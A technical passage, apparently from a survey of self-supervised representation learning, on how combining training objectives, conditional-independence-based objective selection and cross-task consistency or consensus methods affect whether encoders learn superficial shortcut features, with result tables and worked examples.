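| Relative position | 59.2 | 66.8 | 80.5 |
| Colourisation | 62.5 | 65.5 | 76.8 |
| Matching | 53.1 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| Motion | 48.3 | 61.1 | 74.2 |
| Position and colourisation | 66.6 | 68.8 | 79.9 |
| Position and matching | 65.2 | 69.4 | 78.7 |
| Position and motion | 63.7 | 68.8 | 78.7 |
| Position, colourisation and matching | 68.7 | 69.5 | 80.2 |
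| All four | 69.3 | 70.5 | 79.3 |
| Human labels | 85.1 | 74.2 | 80.1 |

Adding any objective to relative position improved both ImageNet classification and object detection. Even motion, the weakest objective on ImageNet, added 4.5 points there. The combinations had the same total computing time as the single objectives (16,800 GPU hours), so longer training can't explain the gains. On distance, relative position alone scored 80.5, slightly higher than any combination, so the distance scores don't support Doersch and Zisserman's conclusion that combining objectives always improves performance.

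When the encoder was trained on the matching objective alone, its ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as training continued. Doersch and Zisserman suggest that matching leads the encoder to record details of texture and low-level shape, which interfere with classification. If so, the encoder was getting better at its objective by learning features that were superficial for recognising objects. With relative position added, accuracy was 12 points higher than with matching alone. That fits the idea that a second objective forces the encoder to learn other features, but the scores don't show whether the encoder stopped recording texture details. Like the PASE teams, Doersch and Zisserman did not probe for superficial features.

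They also tried letting the objectives use different features. Instead of the encoder's final output, each head $n$ received a weighted sum of the outputs of 23 of its units,

$$\sum_{m=1}^{23} \alpha_{n,m}\,\text{Unit}_m,$$

with a lasso (L1) penalty that pushed most of the weights $\alpha_{n,m}$ towards zero. They hoped this would sort the features into groups, from which a later task could select the ones it needed. The heads did choose different units, but their choices were strongly correlated, and most combined low-level with high-level information.

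With the lasso in both training and testing, the scores were 69.4 on ImageNet, 69.0 on detection and 79.5 on distances. Detection was 1.5 points worse than without the lasso, and the other two scores hardly changed. Using the lasso only in testing raised the ImageNet score to 70.2 but also lowered detection. Separating the features gave no clear benefit, but the experiment included no test where a superficial feature changed.

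### When the input reveals the objective

The four objectives use differently prepared inputs. Colourisation uses grey images, while the usual version of relative position replaces two of the three colour channels with noise to hide the colour fringes. Doersch and Zisserman warn that these differences could let the network identify the task from its input and represent only what that task needs.

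This would defeat the consensus constraint even when capacity is very limited. In the example with two laboratories, an encoder with room for one feature kept the voice, because each shortcut worked in only one laboratory's recordings. But that assumed the encoder used the same feature for every recording. If it can tell the laboratories apart by their background noise, it can use its single number to encode the microphone for recordings from the first and the compression trace for recordings from the second. The summed error is then 10 points, compared with 20 for the voice, and the summed cross-entropy is 0.40 instead of 0.65, so joint training would lead the encoder to use the two shortcuts.

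Doersch and Zisserman "harmonised" the objectives' inputs, making them more alike by using grey images for relative position too. They trained encoders with and without this change.

| Training | ImageNet, frozen | Object detection | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 59.2 | 66.8 | 80.2 |
| Position, harmonised | 62.3 | 66.2 | 80.4 |
| Position and colourisation | 66.6 | 68.8 | 79.9 |
| Position and colourisation, harmonised | 68.1 | 68.3 | 79.7 |

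Harmonising raised the ImageNet score of the combination by 1.4 points, but it raised the score of relative position alone by 3.1. An encoder trained on a single objective has no tasks to tell apart, so the 3.1-point gain must have another cause. Grey images probably prepare an encoder better for real photographs than images with two channels of noise do. This may also explain the combination's gain. The two fine-tuned tests showed no clear improvement from harmonising.

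The experiment also left in place other clues to which task an input belonged to. Relative position used patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and colourisation used whole images of 256 by 256. Neither the warning nor the remedy has therefore been properly tested.

PASE largely avoids the problem because its heads work from the same encoding of a recording, so the encoder can't produce one representation for the pitch head and another for the waveform head. This design is worth copying where possible. When the objectives need different inputs, engineers can train a probe to identify the objective from the frozen representation. Accuracy close to chance is reassuring, but high accuracy doesn't show that the encoder treats the objectives differently, only that it could.

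A more direct test is to encode inputs prepared for one objective and check whether the other objectives' heads still work on them, where their tasks allow it. If the relative-position head works on its own patches but fails on ordinary grey ones, the encoder depends on how the inputs were prepared. This dependence also matters for later users, whose photographs may resemble the inputs of only one objective.

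### Small heads and large heads

Pascual and colleagues kept PASE's heads small so that the encoder would have to put useful information in a readable form. But in Doersch and Zisserman's early experiments, adding colourisation with a smaller head made the encoder worse. They eventually gave the colourisation head about 35 million weights, more than the shared network has.

They suspect that the small head forced the last shared layers to do much of the colour prediction, leaving too much colour information in the representation. They didn't measure this, and it does not seem to apply to every objective, since motion segmentation did not clearly need a large head.

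The size of a prediction head can change how prominent a superficial feature is in the representation without removing the feature. In PASE, a small head that predicts the spectrum needs the representation to encode the effect of the recording channel in a form that is easy to decode. A larger head could decode a less convenient form, but the representation would still have to contain the information. An engineer can test this by training two versions with different head sizes and comparing how well linear probes recover the core and superficial features from each.

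### Which objective shapes the encoder

An objective may be included in the loss and still have little influence on the encoder. Suppose that raising one encoder weight strengthens a shortcut. One objective has a steady gradient of −0.50 for this weight, so its loss falls as the weight rises, and the other has a gradient of +0.02. The average is −0.24, so training strengthens the shortcut almost as if the second objective did not exist. The gradients may differ in size only because the two losses are in different units.

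To deal with this, Doersch and Zisserman used a separate RMSProp optimiser for each objective. RMSProp divides a gradient by its recent size, so the two gradients in the example become about −1 and +1, and their steps cancel. With a single optimiser working on the averaged gradient, the steps would not cancel, because it rescales the objectives together.

With separate optimisers, multiplying a loss by a constant does not change the speed of learning. To give one objective more influence, an engineer has to increase its step size or its number of updates. In Doersch and Zisserman's system, each objective updated the encoder as soon as its own machines were ready, so faster objectives could also have had more influence.

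Two objectives conflict when their gradients point in opposing directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the gradients $\mathbf g_k$ and $\mathbf g_l$,

$$\frac{\mathbf g_k\cdot \mathbf g_l}{\lVert \mathbf g_k\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf g_l\rVert},$$

which is negative when a small step that helps one objective harms the other. Conflict makes training harder, but it is also how one objective can push out a feature that another rewards.

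Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* that this competition is strong when the shared layer is narrow and weakens as it widens. They trained small networks on pairs of yes-or-no tasks. With two shared units, the networks reached an average training accuracy of only 76% on each task in the hardest pair. With seven or more, they reached 100% on all pairs. The tasks contained no planted shortcut, but the result fits the earlier examples, in which a wide representation had room for every objective's preferred features. A lack of conflict in a wide encoder is therefore not evidence that the objectives agree on the core feature.

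### Conditional independence

The table of features helps exclude poor combinations but does not say which objectives will help with a given task. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, derived a condition under which an objective is certain to help. Let $X_1$ be the input, $X_2$ the objective's target and $Y$ the label of the eventual task. The condition is

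$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid Y,$$

which means that the input and target are independent given the label. Anyone who knows the label learns nothing more about the target from the input.

In their example, the task is to tell deserts, forests and seas apart, and the objective is colourisation. Someone who knows that a photograph shows a desert can predict its colours fairly well without looking at it. A network given only the grey photograph can therefore predict the colours by identifying the type of landscape.

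The mathematics is short. With squared error, the best prediction of the target is its average given the input. Under the condition, that average is

$$\mathbb E[X_2\mid X_1=x]=\sum_y P(Y=y\mid X_1=x)\;\mathbb E[X_2\mid Y=y].$$

This prediction depends on the input only through the label probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average amounts of red, green and blue are (0.9, 0.7, 0.4) in deserts and (0.1, 0.4, 0.8) in seas. If a grey photograph has an 80% chance of showing a desert and a 20% chance of showing a sea, the best prediction is (0.74, 0.64, 0.48). A linear classifier can recover the 80% from the red value alone, since $(0.74-0.1)/(0.9-0.1) = 0.8$.

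This also requires the labels to have sufficiently different average targets. Formally, the matrix whose rows are the average targets for the $k$ labels must have rank $k$. If deserts and seas had the same average colours, predicting colours would not help distinguish them. When both requirements hold, the number of labelled examples needed to train the final classifier grows with $k$ and not with the complexity of the network.

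#### What the condition does to a shortcut

The condition fails when the input and target share a superficial feature that the label doesn't determine. PASE's spectrum target is an example, because it contains the effect of the recording channel.

If a superficial feature appears only in the input and is unrelated to the label, it does not affect the label probabilities, so the ideal encoder for predicting the label drops it. This guarantee is stronger than the one joint training gives by itself, because it holds even when the encoder has enough capacity to keep the feature.

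But a superficial feature that predicts the label can remain even when the condition holds perfectly. In the example with angry and calm speech, the log-odds of anger were $2.20\,c+2.94\,s$, where $c$ is the voice and $s$ the microphone. An objective that met the condition would train the encoder to output a number that depends only on these log-odds.

| Voice suggests | Microphone suggests | Probability of anger |
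|---|---|---|
| Anger | Anger | 0.994 |
| Calm | Anger | 0.679 |
| Anger | Calm | 0.321 |
| Calm | Calm | 0.006 |

Retraining the last layer on balanced data would not fully repair this representation. The best rule based on the voice is 90% accurate, but the best threshold on these probabilities is only 70% accurate, because no single threshold separates the cases where the voice sounds angry from those where it sounds calm. An encoder that kept the voice and microphone as separate numbers would be easier to correct.

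#### Approximate independence

Lee and colleagues call exact independence a strong assumption that rarely holds in practice, and they extend the theory in two ways. The label may need help from hidden variables $Z$. For example, knowing that a photograph shows a building is not enough to fill in a missing part, but knowing its style and the position of its windows as well may nearly be. Independence can also be approximate. They measure the shortfall as

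$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{CI}}^2=\mathbb E\,\Big\lVert \mathbb E[X_2\mid X_1]-\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[X_2\mid Y,Z]\,\big|\,X_1\big]\Big\rVert^2,$$

the average squared gap between the best prediction from the full input and the best prediction that uses the input only to infer $Y$ and $Z$. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the final classifier's extra error is then at most

$$\sigma^2\frac{d_2}{n_2}+\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{CI}}^2}{\beta^2}+\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{pre}}^2}{\beta^2}.$$

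The first term comes from having only $n_2$ labelled examples with noise $\sigma$ and a target of $d_2$ numbers. The second comes from imperfect independence, and the third from an encoder that has not fully learned its objective. A larger $\beta$ means the target is more strongly related to the label and hidden variables, which shrinks the last two terms. In simulations where Lee and colleagues mixed more and more of the input into the target, the error grew in proportion to $\epsilon_{\mathrm{CI}}$.

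The bound applies to data from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover cases where a microphone no longer predicts a label. Lee and colleagues also stress that approximate independence is sufficient but not necessary, so an objective may help for other reasons.

Checking the condition requires some labelled data, because it compares inputs and targets among examples with the same label. Without labels, an engineer can measure whether the input predicts the target, but not whether it does so through the label or the microphone.

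### Scoring speech objectives before training

Zaiem, Parcollet and Essid (2021), in *Conditional Independence for Pretext Task Selection in Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, turned the theory into a score for speech objectives. It requires a labelled data set for the eventual task but no training of an encoder. They first group the recordings by label, such as the speaker or the speech sound. Within each group $c$ of $n_c$ recordings, they compare every pair in two ways. The matrix $K_c$ records how similar the two sound, using spectrograms shrunk to a fixed length, and $L_c$ records how similar their target values are, such as their average pitch. The score for the group is

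$$\mathrm{HSIC}_c=\frac{1}{n_c^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(K_c H L_c H),\qquad H=I-\tfrac{1}{n_c}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}.$$

HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. The matrix $H$ subtracts averages, so the score is high if recordings that sound more alike than usual also have more similar targets than usual. The final score is the average over groups, weighted by size. A low score means the target is closer to independent of the sound given the label, so the objective should be more useful.

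They tested seven targets, including pitch, loudness, the rate at which the wave crosses zero, and the ratio of harmonic sound to noise. For each target, they trained a PASE-like encoder to predict it along with the spectrogram and MFCCs. The scores predicted the encoders' errors in recognising speech sounds with a rank correlation of 0.93. For errors in recognising speakers, the correlation was only 0.48, which could easily be chance with seven targets.

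In the same study, encoders trained on a group of the best-scoring targets had an error of 15.35% in recognizing speech sounds, against 16.77% for those trained on a group of the worst-scoring targets. In recognizing speakers, the equal error rates were 6.40% and 7.33%. The groups differed in size (three targets or four), and these encoders were fine-tuned, so the results are weak evidence of what the frozen representations contained.

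#### From scores to weights

Zaiem, Parcollet and colleagues (2021), in *Pretext Tasks Selection for Multitask Self-Supervised Audio Representation Learning*, extended the score to combinations. Each target gets a weight $\lambda_i$, the weights add up to 1, and a program adjusts them to minimise the score of the weighted targets taken together. The encoder then trains on

$$L_{\text{mel}}+L_{\text{mfcc}}+\sum_i\lambda_i L_i.$$

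The softmax version gives every target some weight, while sparsemax can set weights to exactly zero. The researchers compared both versions with giving all seven targets a weight of 1, and with two standard methods of selecting four targets. Max-relevance (MRMR) favours targets that score well and overlap little with each other. Recursive elimination repeatedly drops the target that is least useful to a classifier. All the encoders stayed frozen.

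| Selection | Words, error | Speakers, equal error rate | Emotion, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 21.98% | 11.90% | 56.4% |
| Max-relevance | 18.94% | 10.56% | 59.6% |
| Recursive elimination | 20.02% | 11.91% | 55.8% |
| Softmax weights | 13.17% | 9.24% | 60.6% |
| Sparsemax weights | 17.18% | 8.63% | 60.8% |

The same speech recogniser had a word error of 17.3% when it received plain spectrograms without a self-supervised encoder. Training the encoder on all seven targets at full weight was worse than using no encoder, so adding objectives can do harm. Softmax weights cut the error to 13.17%.

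Part of this gain may come from lowering the total weight of the seven targets, not from how the method divides that weight among them. Their weights add up to 7 in the first row, 4 in the next two and 1 in the last two, while the spectrogram and MFCC losses always have a weight of 1 each. Word error falls as the seven targets' total weight falls. A fairer baseline would give each of the seven targets a weight of one seventh, but the paper doesn't include one.

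The best weights also depend on the task. On the speaker task, an encoder with the softmax weights chosen for words had an equal error rate of 10.55%, compared with 8.63% for the best weights chosen for speakers. This is a problem for an encoder like PASE, which is meant for many tasks, because the theory conditions on a single label $Y$ and such an encoder doesn't have one. Weights did transfer between related tasks. Those computed on recordings of solo instruments also helped to recognise instruments playing together, raising the F1 score from 62.9 with all the targets to 65.4 with sparsemax.

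The researchers then added the weighted targets to wav2vec 2.0. With the encoder frozen, the word error rate fell from 17.93% to 16.70%, and the equal error rate on the speaker task fell from 7.20% to 6.57%. Giving every target a weight of 0.5 achieved more than half of each gain (17.23% and 6.80%). After fine-tuning, equal weights did slightly better than the chosen ones on the speaker task, so careful selection matters less when the main objective is already strong.

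#### What the score misses

Zaiem and colleagues acknowledge that their method drops two assumptions of the theory. Their networks are not linear, and HSIC is not the quantity in Lee and colleagues' bound. The method therefore keeps the theory's intuition but is not covered by its guarantee.

Exact independence is also nearly impossible for these targets. Pitch, for example, is computed from the recording, so it could be independent of the recording given the label only if every recording with that label had the same pitch. The score therefore compares degrees of dependence. A target that never varies would get a perfect score, since its HSIC is zero, but the encoder would learn nothing from predicting it. Fixing the sum of the weights prevents the program from shrinking them all to zero, but it does not ensure that a target varies with the label.

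A superficial feature can have no effect on the score. If each speaker's recordings form one group and each speaker always uses the same microphone, the channel does not vary within any group. It therefore adds nothing to the score, even for a target that depends heavily on it. Channel information affects the score only if some speakers use more than one microphone.

The chosen weights give mixed evidence about this. Loudness and zero crossings depend on the microphone's sensitivity or hiss, and sparsemax gave them no weight for recognising either words or speakers. But for speakers, it gave the largest weight, 0.45, to the ratio of harmonic sound to noise, which hiss also affects. The method evidently does not reliably screen out targets that depend on the microphone.

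An engineer who knows which microphone made each recording can also use HSIC to measure how much a target depends on the microphone, by setting $K_{ij}$ to 1 if two recordings come from the same microphone and to 0 otherwise. The results can fill in the table of features and objectives without labels for the eventual task. This method works only for objectives that compute a target from each recording, so matching objectives such as LIM still need a separate test.

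The original score takes little compute. On speaker data, finding the weights took about six hours on 20 processors. Training a single small encoder took about 30 hours on a GPU, and searching that way would need many such runs. Results with 20 speakers were close to those with 1,000, so a small labelled set can be enough to choose the objectives, provided that it includes examples in which the superficial feature and the label disagree.

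### Diversity counts more than number

Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, analyse how the mix of tasks affects what a shared representation can learn. In their basic model, each task $t$ predicts its label from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, with weights $\beta_t$. All the tasks' weight vectors lie in a space of only $k$ directions, which the shared representation has to find. The measure of diversity is $\lambda_k$, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of

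$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_t\beta_t^{\top}.$$

It is small when few tasks use one of the directions, or use it only weakly. With $T$ tasks and $n$ examples per task, the best achievable error in finding the directions is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_k nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_k^2n^2T}}$$

until it reaches its maximum of 1.

In one of their examples, all tasks but one depend on the same direction, and the remaining task depends on another. Then $\lambda_k$ is $1/T$, so adding tasks of the common kind lowers it. With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples per task, the expression is about 0.10 for 10 tasks and 0.11 for 100, so the extra 90 tasks do not help to find the rare direction. If half the tasks used each direction, the same increase from 10 to 100 tasks would lower the expression from about 0.045 to 0.014.

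By the same reasoning, adding another spectrum head to PASE+ would do little to help the encoder learn a feature that only the prosody head needs. However, the theory applies to much simpler models than PASE, and it does not distinguish useful directions from superficial ones. If the rare direction encoded the microphone, a more diverse set of tasks would help the encoder learn that too.

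## Penalising disagreement between predictions

Joint training doesn't compare the heads' predictions, however varied the objectives are. The stricter form of consensus penalises two predictors when their estimates of the same thing differ. This penalty can expose a shortcut that only one predictor uses, even on unlabelled data. If both predictors use the shortcut, the penalty can't expose it and may even make training more likely to favour it.

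### Co-training

The idea comes from research on learning with few labels. In 1998, Blum and Mitchell introduced co-training for examples that have two views, with one rule predicting the label from each view. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) gives the example of deciding whether a noun phrase refers to a person, an organisation or a place, where one rule can use the phrase itself and the other the words around it. Co-training fits both rules to a few labelled examples, uses them to label some of the unlabelled ones, and then fits them again using the new labels.

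In a related method, co-regularisation, the rules don't create labels. As *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) describes it, training directly lowers the rules' errors on labelled data and their disagreement on unlabelled data. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the rules and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the two views, the loss has the form

$$\text{error}(h_1)+\text{error}(h_2)+\lambda\,P\big(h_1(x_1)\neq h_2(x_2)\big),$$

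where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### How disagreement can bound the error

Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the rate at which two rules disagree puts an upper limit on how often each is wrong, provided that the rules use separate views of the data that are independent given the label. Under this condition, only the label connects the two views, so rules that agree more often than chance must both be picking up information about the label. Lee and colleagues later applied the same condition to an input and its training target.

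The simplest case has two labels. Suppose that, for examples with a given label, the rules are wrong with probabilities $e_1$ and $e_2$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

$$d = e_1(1-e_2)+(1-e_1)e_2 = e_1 + e_2(1-2e_1).$$

If both rules are wrong 10% of the time, they disagree on $0.09+0.09$, or 18%, of the examples. If $e_1$ is below one half, the last term can't be negative, so $e_1$ is at most $d$. The same holds for $e_2$. An engineer can therefore bound both error rates without labels by counting disagreements.

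Disagreement alone cannot show that the rules are better than chance, however. If the two error rates are equal, solving for them gives

$$e = \frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-2d}}{2},$$

so 18% disagreement fits an error of either 10% or 90%. In the second case, the rules have learned to separate angry from calm speech but have swapped the names. A few labelled examples are enough to tell which case applies. Two rules that always answer "angry" also never disagree, although they are wrong about every calm recording.

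The full theorem covers any number of classes, limited data and rules that sometimes give no answer. For rules that always answer, take the examples that the second rule puts in class $i$, and let $D_i$ be the share of them that the first rule puts in another class. Up to a renaming of the classes, the first rule's error on class $i$ is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{D_i+\epsilon_i}{1-2D_i-2\epsilon_i},$$

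provided that the denominator is positive for every class. The term $\epsilon_i$ allows for sampling error. With plenty of data, 18% disagreement gives a bound of 28%, which is loose when the true error is 10%. At 2% disagreement, the bound is 2.1%.

The sampling term shrinks with more unlabelled data but grows with the number of bits needed to describe the rules. The bound therefore suits the short lists of text rules that Dasgupta and colleagues had in mind. For two networks with a million 32-bit weights each, reducing $\epsilon_i$ to 0.1 would take more than two billion examples per class. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect disagreement to be informative for modern encoders, but it doesn't give them a usable guarantee.

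### When both rules use the same shortcut

Two rules that fail on the same 10% of examples never disagree, so the penalty is zero. Cases in between follow from a short formula. If both rules have error $e$ and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$ given the label, they disagree with probability

$$d = 2e(1-e)(1-\rho).$$

If two predictors each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 9% of the examples. An engineer who assumed independence would infer from this disagreement an error rate of 4.7%, less than half the true figure. Dasgupta and colleagues write that the independence condition is at best approximately true in practice.

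The effect of a disagreement penalty on a shortcut depends on which views contain the shortcut and where the unlabelled data come from. Suppose a laboratory films people speaking angrily or calmly. Vocal tension and facial expression each predict the label correctly 90% of the time. The microphone predicts it correctly 95% of the time in this laboratory but only half the time in another. Errors in the three clues are independent given the label. The table shows how often two rules disagree.

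| First rule uses | Second rule uses | Disagreement, same laboratory | Disagreement, other laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Face | 18% | 18% |
| Microphone | Face | 14% | 50% |
| Microphone | Microphone | 0% | 0% |

In the training laboratory, the microphone rule is right more often than the voice rule, so it disagrees with the face rule less often. A penalty computed on those recordings would therefore favour the shortcut. On unlabelled recordings from the other laboratory, the microphone rule disagrees with the face rule half the time. If the engineer computes the penalty there, a weight $\lambda$ above about 0.16 gives the voice rule the lower loss. So the method can reject a shortcut without labels from the other laboratory, but it needs recordings from there.

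The last row applies when both views contain the microphone, for example because they are two halves of the same recording. The penalty can then cause the problem it is supposed to prevent. Suppose the microphone rules are right only 85% of the time in training. Without a penalty, two voice rules have a lower summed error (20 points) than two microphone rules (30 points). But if the voice rules' errors are independent, they disagree 18% of the time, while the microphone rules never do. With a penalty weight above 0.56, training would produce the microphone rules.

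### Depth by way of surface normals

*Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea of agreement to networks that predict different properties of a photographed scene, such as depth and surface normals (the direction each point on a surface faces). These properties constrain each other because they describe the same scene. If the predicted depths form a ball where the predicted normals indicate a flat surface, at least one prediction is wrong.

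Let $f_n$ predict the normals $n$ from an image $x$, let $f_d$ predict the depth $d$, and let a third network $g$ convert normals to depth. The basic loss is

$$|f_n(x)-n| + |g(f_n(x))-f_d(x)| + |f_d(x)-d|.$$

The first and last terms are the ordinary errors. The middle term is the disagreement between the depth predicted through the normals and the depth predicted directly. Because $g$ learns from data, nobody has to work out a formula relating the two properties.

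Zamir and colleagues then replaced this loss with one that is easier to train. By the triangle inequality, the middle term is at most

$$|g(f_n(x))-d| + |f_d(x)-d|,$$

which compares each prediction with the true depth. They also replaced the true depth in the first of these terms with $g(n)$, the depth that the conversion network derives from the true normals. The normals network finally trains on

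$$|f_n(x)-n| + |g(f_n(x))-g(n)|.$$

The two networks can now train separately, and the normals network needs no depth labels. Mistakes in $g$ also do less harm, because both terms are zero when the normals are right, however inaccurate $g$ is.

This final loss no longer compares two predictions. Zamir and colleagues justify the change by noting that perfect predictions minimise both losses, but real networks are never perfect, and the two losses penalise their mistakes differently. Suppose the true depth is 2 metres and both routes give 2.5. The original disagreement term is zero, while the new term is about 0.5 if $g$ is accurate. The new loss therefore penalises mistakes that the two routes share. But it needs a label for every image, so it can't use unlabelled images from a new setting to reject a shortcut. A shortcut that gives the right answer throughout the training data lowers both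 terms of the new loss.

The extra term mainly changes how much each error counts. Most pixels in an indoor photograph show flat walls, floors and ceilings, so a plain average of the errors hardly reflects fine detail. A network that converts surface normals to curvature responds mostly where the normals change, so comparing predictions after this conversion gives those places more weight. Zamir and colleagues used several such conversions at once, and sometimes chained two of them.

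#### Results on indoor scenes

They trained on Taskonomy, a collection of 4 million indoor photographs, and also tested on 1,227 images from Replica, a set of detailed 3D indoor scenes that they did not train on. The table compares their method with a network that has one shared encoder and with separately trained networks. Lower numbers are better.

| Measure | Shared encoder | Separate networks | Consistency training |
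|---|---|---|---|
| Normals, Taskonomy | 7.07 | 5.95 | 6.08 |
| Depth, Taskonomy | 2.81 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Normals, Replica | 6.03 | 4.96 | 4.80 |
| Depth, Replica | 2.44 | 1.99 | 1.63 |
| Depth derived from predicted normals, Taskonomy | 8.78 | 8.17 | 4.32 |
| Depth derived from predicted normals, Replica | 5.58 | 4.69 | 2.07 |

Consistency training roughly halved the error of the derived depth. Some of that gain is expected because the training loss includes the same kind of comparison. Random conversion networks gave no such gain, so the improvement depends on a learned relation between the properties. The direct errors on Taskonomy hardly changed and were slightly higher than for separate networks. On Replica the direct errors fell, with depth error down 18%, which is better evidence that the method helps on new data.

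The pattern was sharper with only 0.25% of the training data. Consistency training raised the direct error for surface normals on Taskonomy from 8.17 to 9.19, but lowered it on Replica from 7.61 to 7.28.

#### Results on changed images

Zamir and colleagues also tested the networks on blurred photographs, scenes from the video game Doom, and ApolloScape, a set of outdoor driving scenes. They measured the error before and after fine-tuning on a few labelled images from each new domain (128 for blurred photographs or Doom, and 8 for ApolloScape).

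| Images | Plain network | Consistency training | Plain, fine-tuned | Consistency, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 53.0 | 46.2 | 20.4 | 17.4 |
| Doom | 64.5 | 54.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| ApolloScape | 59.1 | 55.8 | 46.0 | 40.5 |

Consistency training lowered the error in every case, by 6% to 16% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a small number of labelled images helped much more on the blurred and Doom images, cutting the plain network's error by more than half.

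The paper suggests that consistency constraints "may reduce" networks' tendency to learn superficial cues, and cites better performance on new data in support. But blurring a photograph or switching to images from a video game changes many things at once. A network could perform better because it had learned fine geometric detail more accurately, without relying any less on a particular superficial feature. Separating these explanations would require test images in which a known superficial feature points to the wrong answer.

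#### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement is also useful after training. Zamir and colleagues define a consistency energy, which is the average difference, on a common scale, between a direct prediction of a property and predictions of it by other routes. Calculating it requires no labels. On Taskonomy, it had a correlation of 0.67 with the true error, explaining about 45% of the variation. It also separated Doom and driving images from indoor photographs with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for an existing method for detecting unusual inputs.

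An engineer could use a high energy as a sign that an image is unlike the training data or that a prediction is unreliable. A low energy is less informative, because predictions can agree and still be wrong. For example, if a large mirror makes both the depth network and the normals network predict a room behind the wall, their predictions may agree perfectly. The routes all start from the same photograph, so they aren't independent enough for their agreement to be strong evidence.

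### Many routes, one vote

*Semi-Supervised Learning for Multi-Task Scene Understanding by Neural Graph Consensus* (Leordeanu, Pirvu and colleagues, 2020) uses agreement between different predictions of the same scene property to create training targets for unlabelled images. The method uses a graph in which each node is a property of the scene, such as depth, surface normals or the class of every pixel. Each connection is a small network that predicts one property from another, or from the image. Many routes can therefore lead from the image to the same property, each giving its own prediction.

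Training starts with labelled images, on which each network learns separately. On a new set of unlabelled images, the routes to a property then produce a joint answer, which is the median for numerical properties and the majority vote for classes. Every network that predicts this property retrains on the joint answer, and the process repeats with more images. If the joint answer is an average, the loss for network $c$, which predicts property $q$, is

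$$\sum\Big(x_q^{(c)}-\frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{a=1}^{N_q}x_q^{(a)}\Big)^2,$$

where $x_q^{(a)}$ is the prediction of route $a$, $N_q$ is the number of routes, and the outer sum runs over the images.

The theory behind this assumes that the routes' errors are independent and unbiased, so that they cancel as the number of routes grows. If five routes are each wrong on 10% of images and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.9%. If they instead all fail on the same images because they share a shortcut, the majority is still wrong on 10%, and retraining teaches every network the same mistakes.

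Leordeanu and colleagues tested the method on simulated images from a drone flying over a virtual city. They used 8,000 labelled images for training and two unlabelled sets of 10,000 each. The table gives the results on a further 10,000 images.

| Property | Direct network, labels only | Direct network, after two rounds | Joint answer, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, error | 4.98 m | 3.95 m | 3.30 m |
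| Normals relative to the camera, error | 8.49° | 7.68° | 7.45° |
| Pixel classes, mIoU | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.526 |
| Position of the drone, error | 25.8 m | 15.6 m | 12.1 m |

Unlabelled images clearly helped the direct networks, but much of the improvement in the joint answer came from combining several predictions. The joint answer had a depth error of 3.49 metres before any retraining. Leordeanu and colleagues built an ordinary ensemble of the same number of networks for each task, without routes through other properties. Its depth error was 3.35 metres and its mIoU 0.525, almost the same as the full method's. So the results are weak evidence on whether agreement between different properties is better than averaging several networks for one property.

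Before retraining, the joint answer was more accurate on pixel classes than two methods that share features between tasks (mIoU of 0.498 against 0.315 and 0.368), but it had a larger error on normals (7.8° against 6.8° and 6.5°). These methods also used different networks, so the differences don't isolate the effect of consensus.

### Adapting to new scenes without labels

Voting among the routes can also be applied to images from a new source. In *Self-Supervised Learning in Multi-Task Graphs through Iterative Consensus Shift*, Haller, Burceanu and Leordeanu (2021) ran existing "expert" networks, including Zamir and colleagues' networks for depth and normals, on unlabelled images from Replica and from Hypersim, another set of synthetic indoor scenes. They used the experts' outputs as the first training targets for a graph of 13 properties, which then went through two rounds of voting and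 retraining.

Their voting method, CShift, gives each route a different weight at every pixel. The main version sets the weights using a measure of how similar two images look, and takes the weighted median as the new target. The table compares the errors of CShift, the experts and a plain average of the routes after the second round.

| Method | Replica, depth | Replica, normals | Hypersim, depth | Hypersim, normals |
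|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.58 | 8.30 | 15.11 | 9.10 |
| Plain average | 12.87 | 7.91 | 14.20 | 9.90 |
| CShift | 12.71 | 7.61 | 13.75 | 9.02 |

CShift improved on the experts in all four columns, though only by 0.9% for normals on Hypersim. The plain average made those normals worse. In another test, Haller and colleagues started from six experts, of increasing quality, that recognise objects and surfaces in Hypersim. CShift lowered the error of all six, by 15.7% for the weakest and 5.5% for the strongest. Plain averaging raised the error of the best four, so more agreement is evidently not enough when many of the routes are poor.

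The experiment also shows how a mistake could become part of the consensus. Every connection in the graph first learns from the experts' outputs. If the depth expert consistently put windows at the wrong distance, the networks that derive depth from edges or normals would learn to do the same, and their predictions would then add votes for the wrong distance. CShift can correct errors that differ from route to route, such as noise or a missed object, but not an error that all the routes have learned.

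Marcu, Pirvu and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to real drone video in *Self-supervised Hypergraphs for Learning Multiple World Interpretations*. Their data set covers seven places for training and three for testing, including one in Norway that looks very different from the rest. People labelled 233 of the training frames by hand. In the third round, the networks retrain on unlabelled frames from the test scenes, and Marcu and colleagues report that this improves performance there. Like the penalty in the two-laboratory example, the method benefits from unlabelled data from the place where the system will run.

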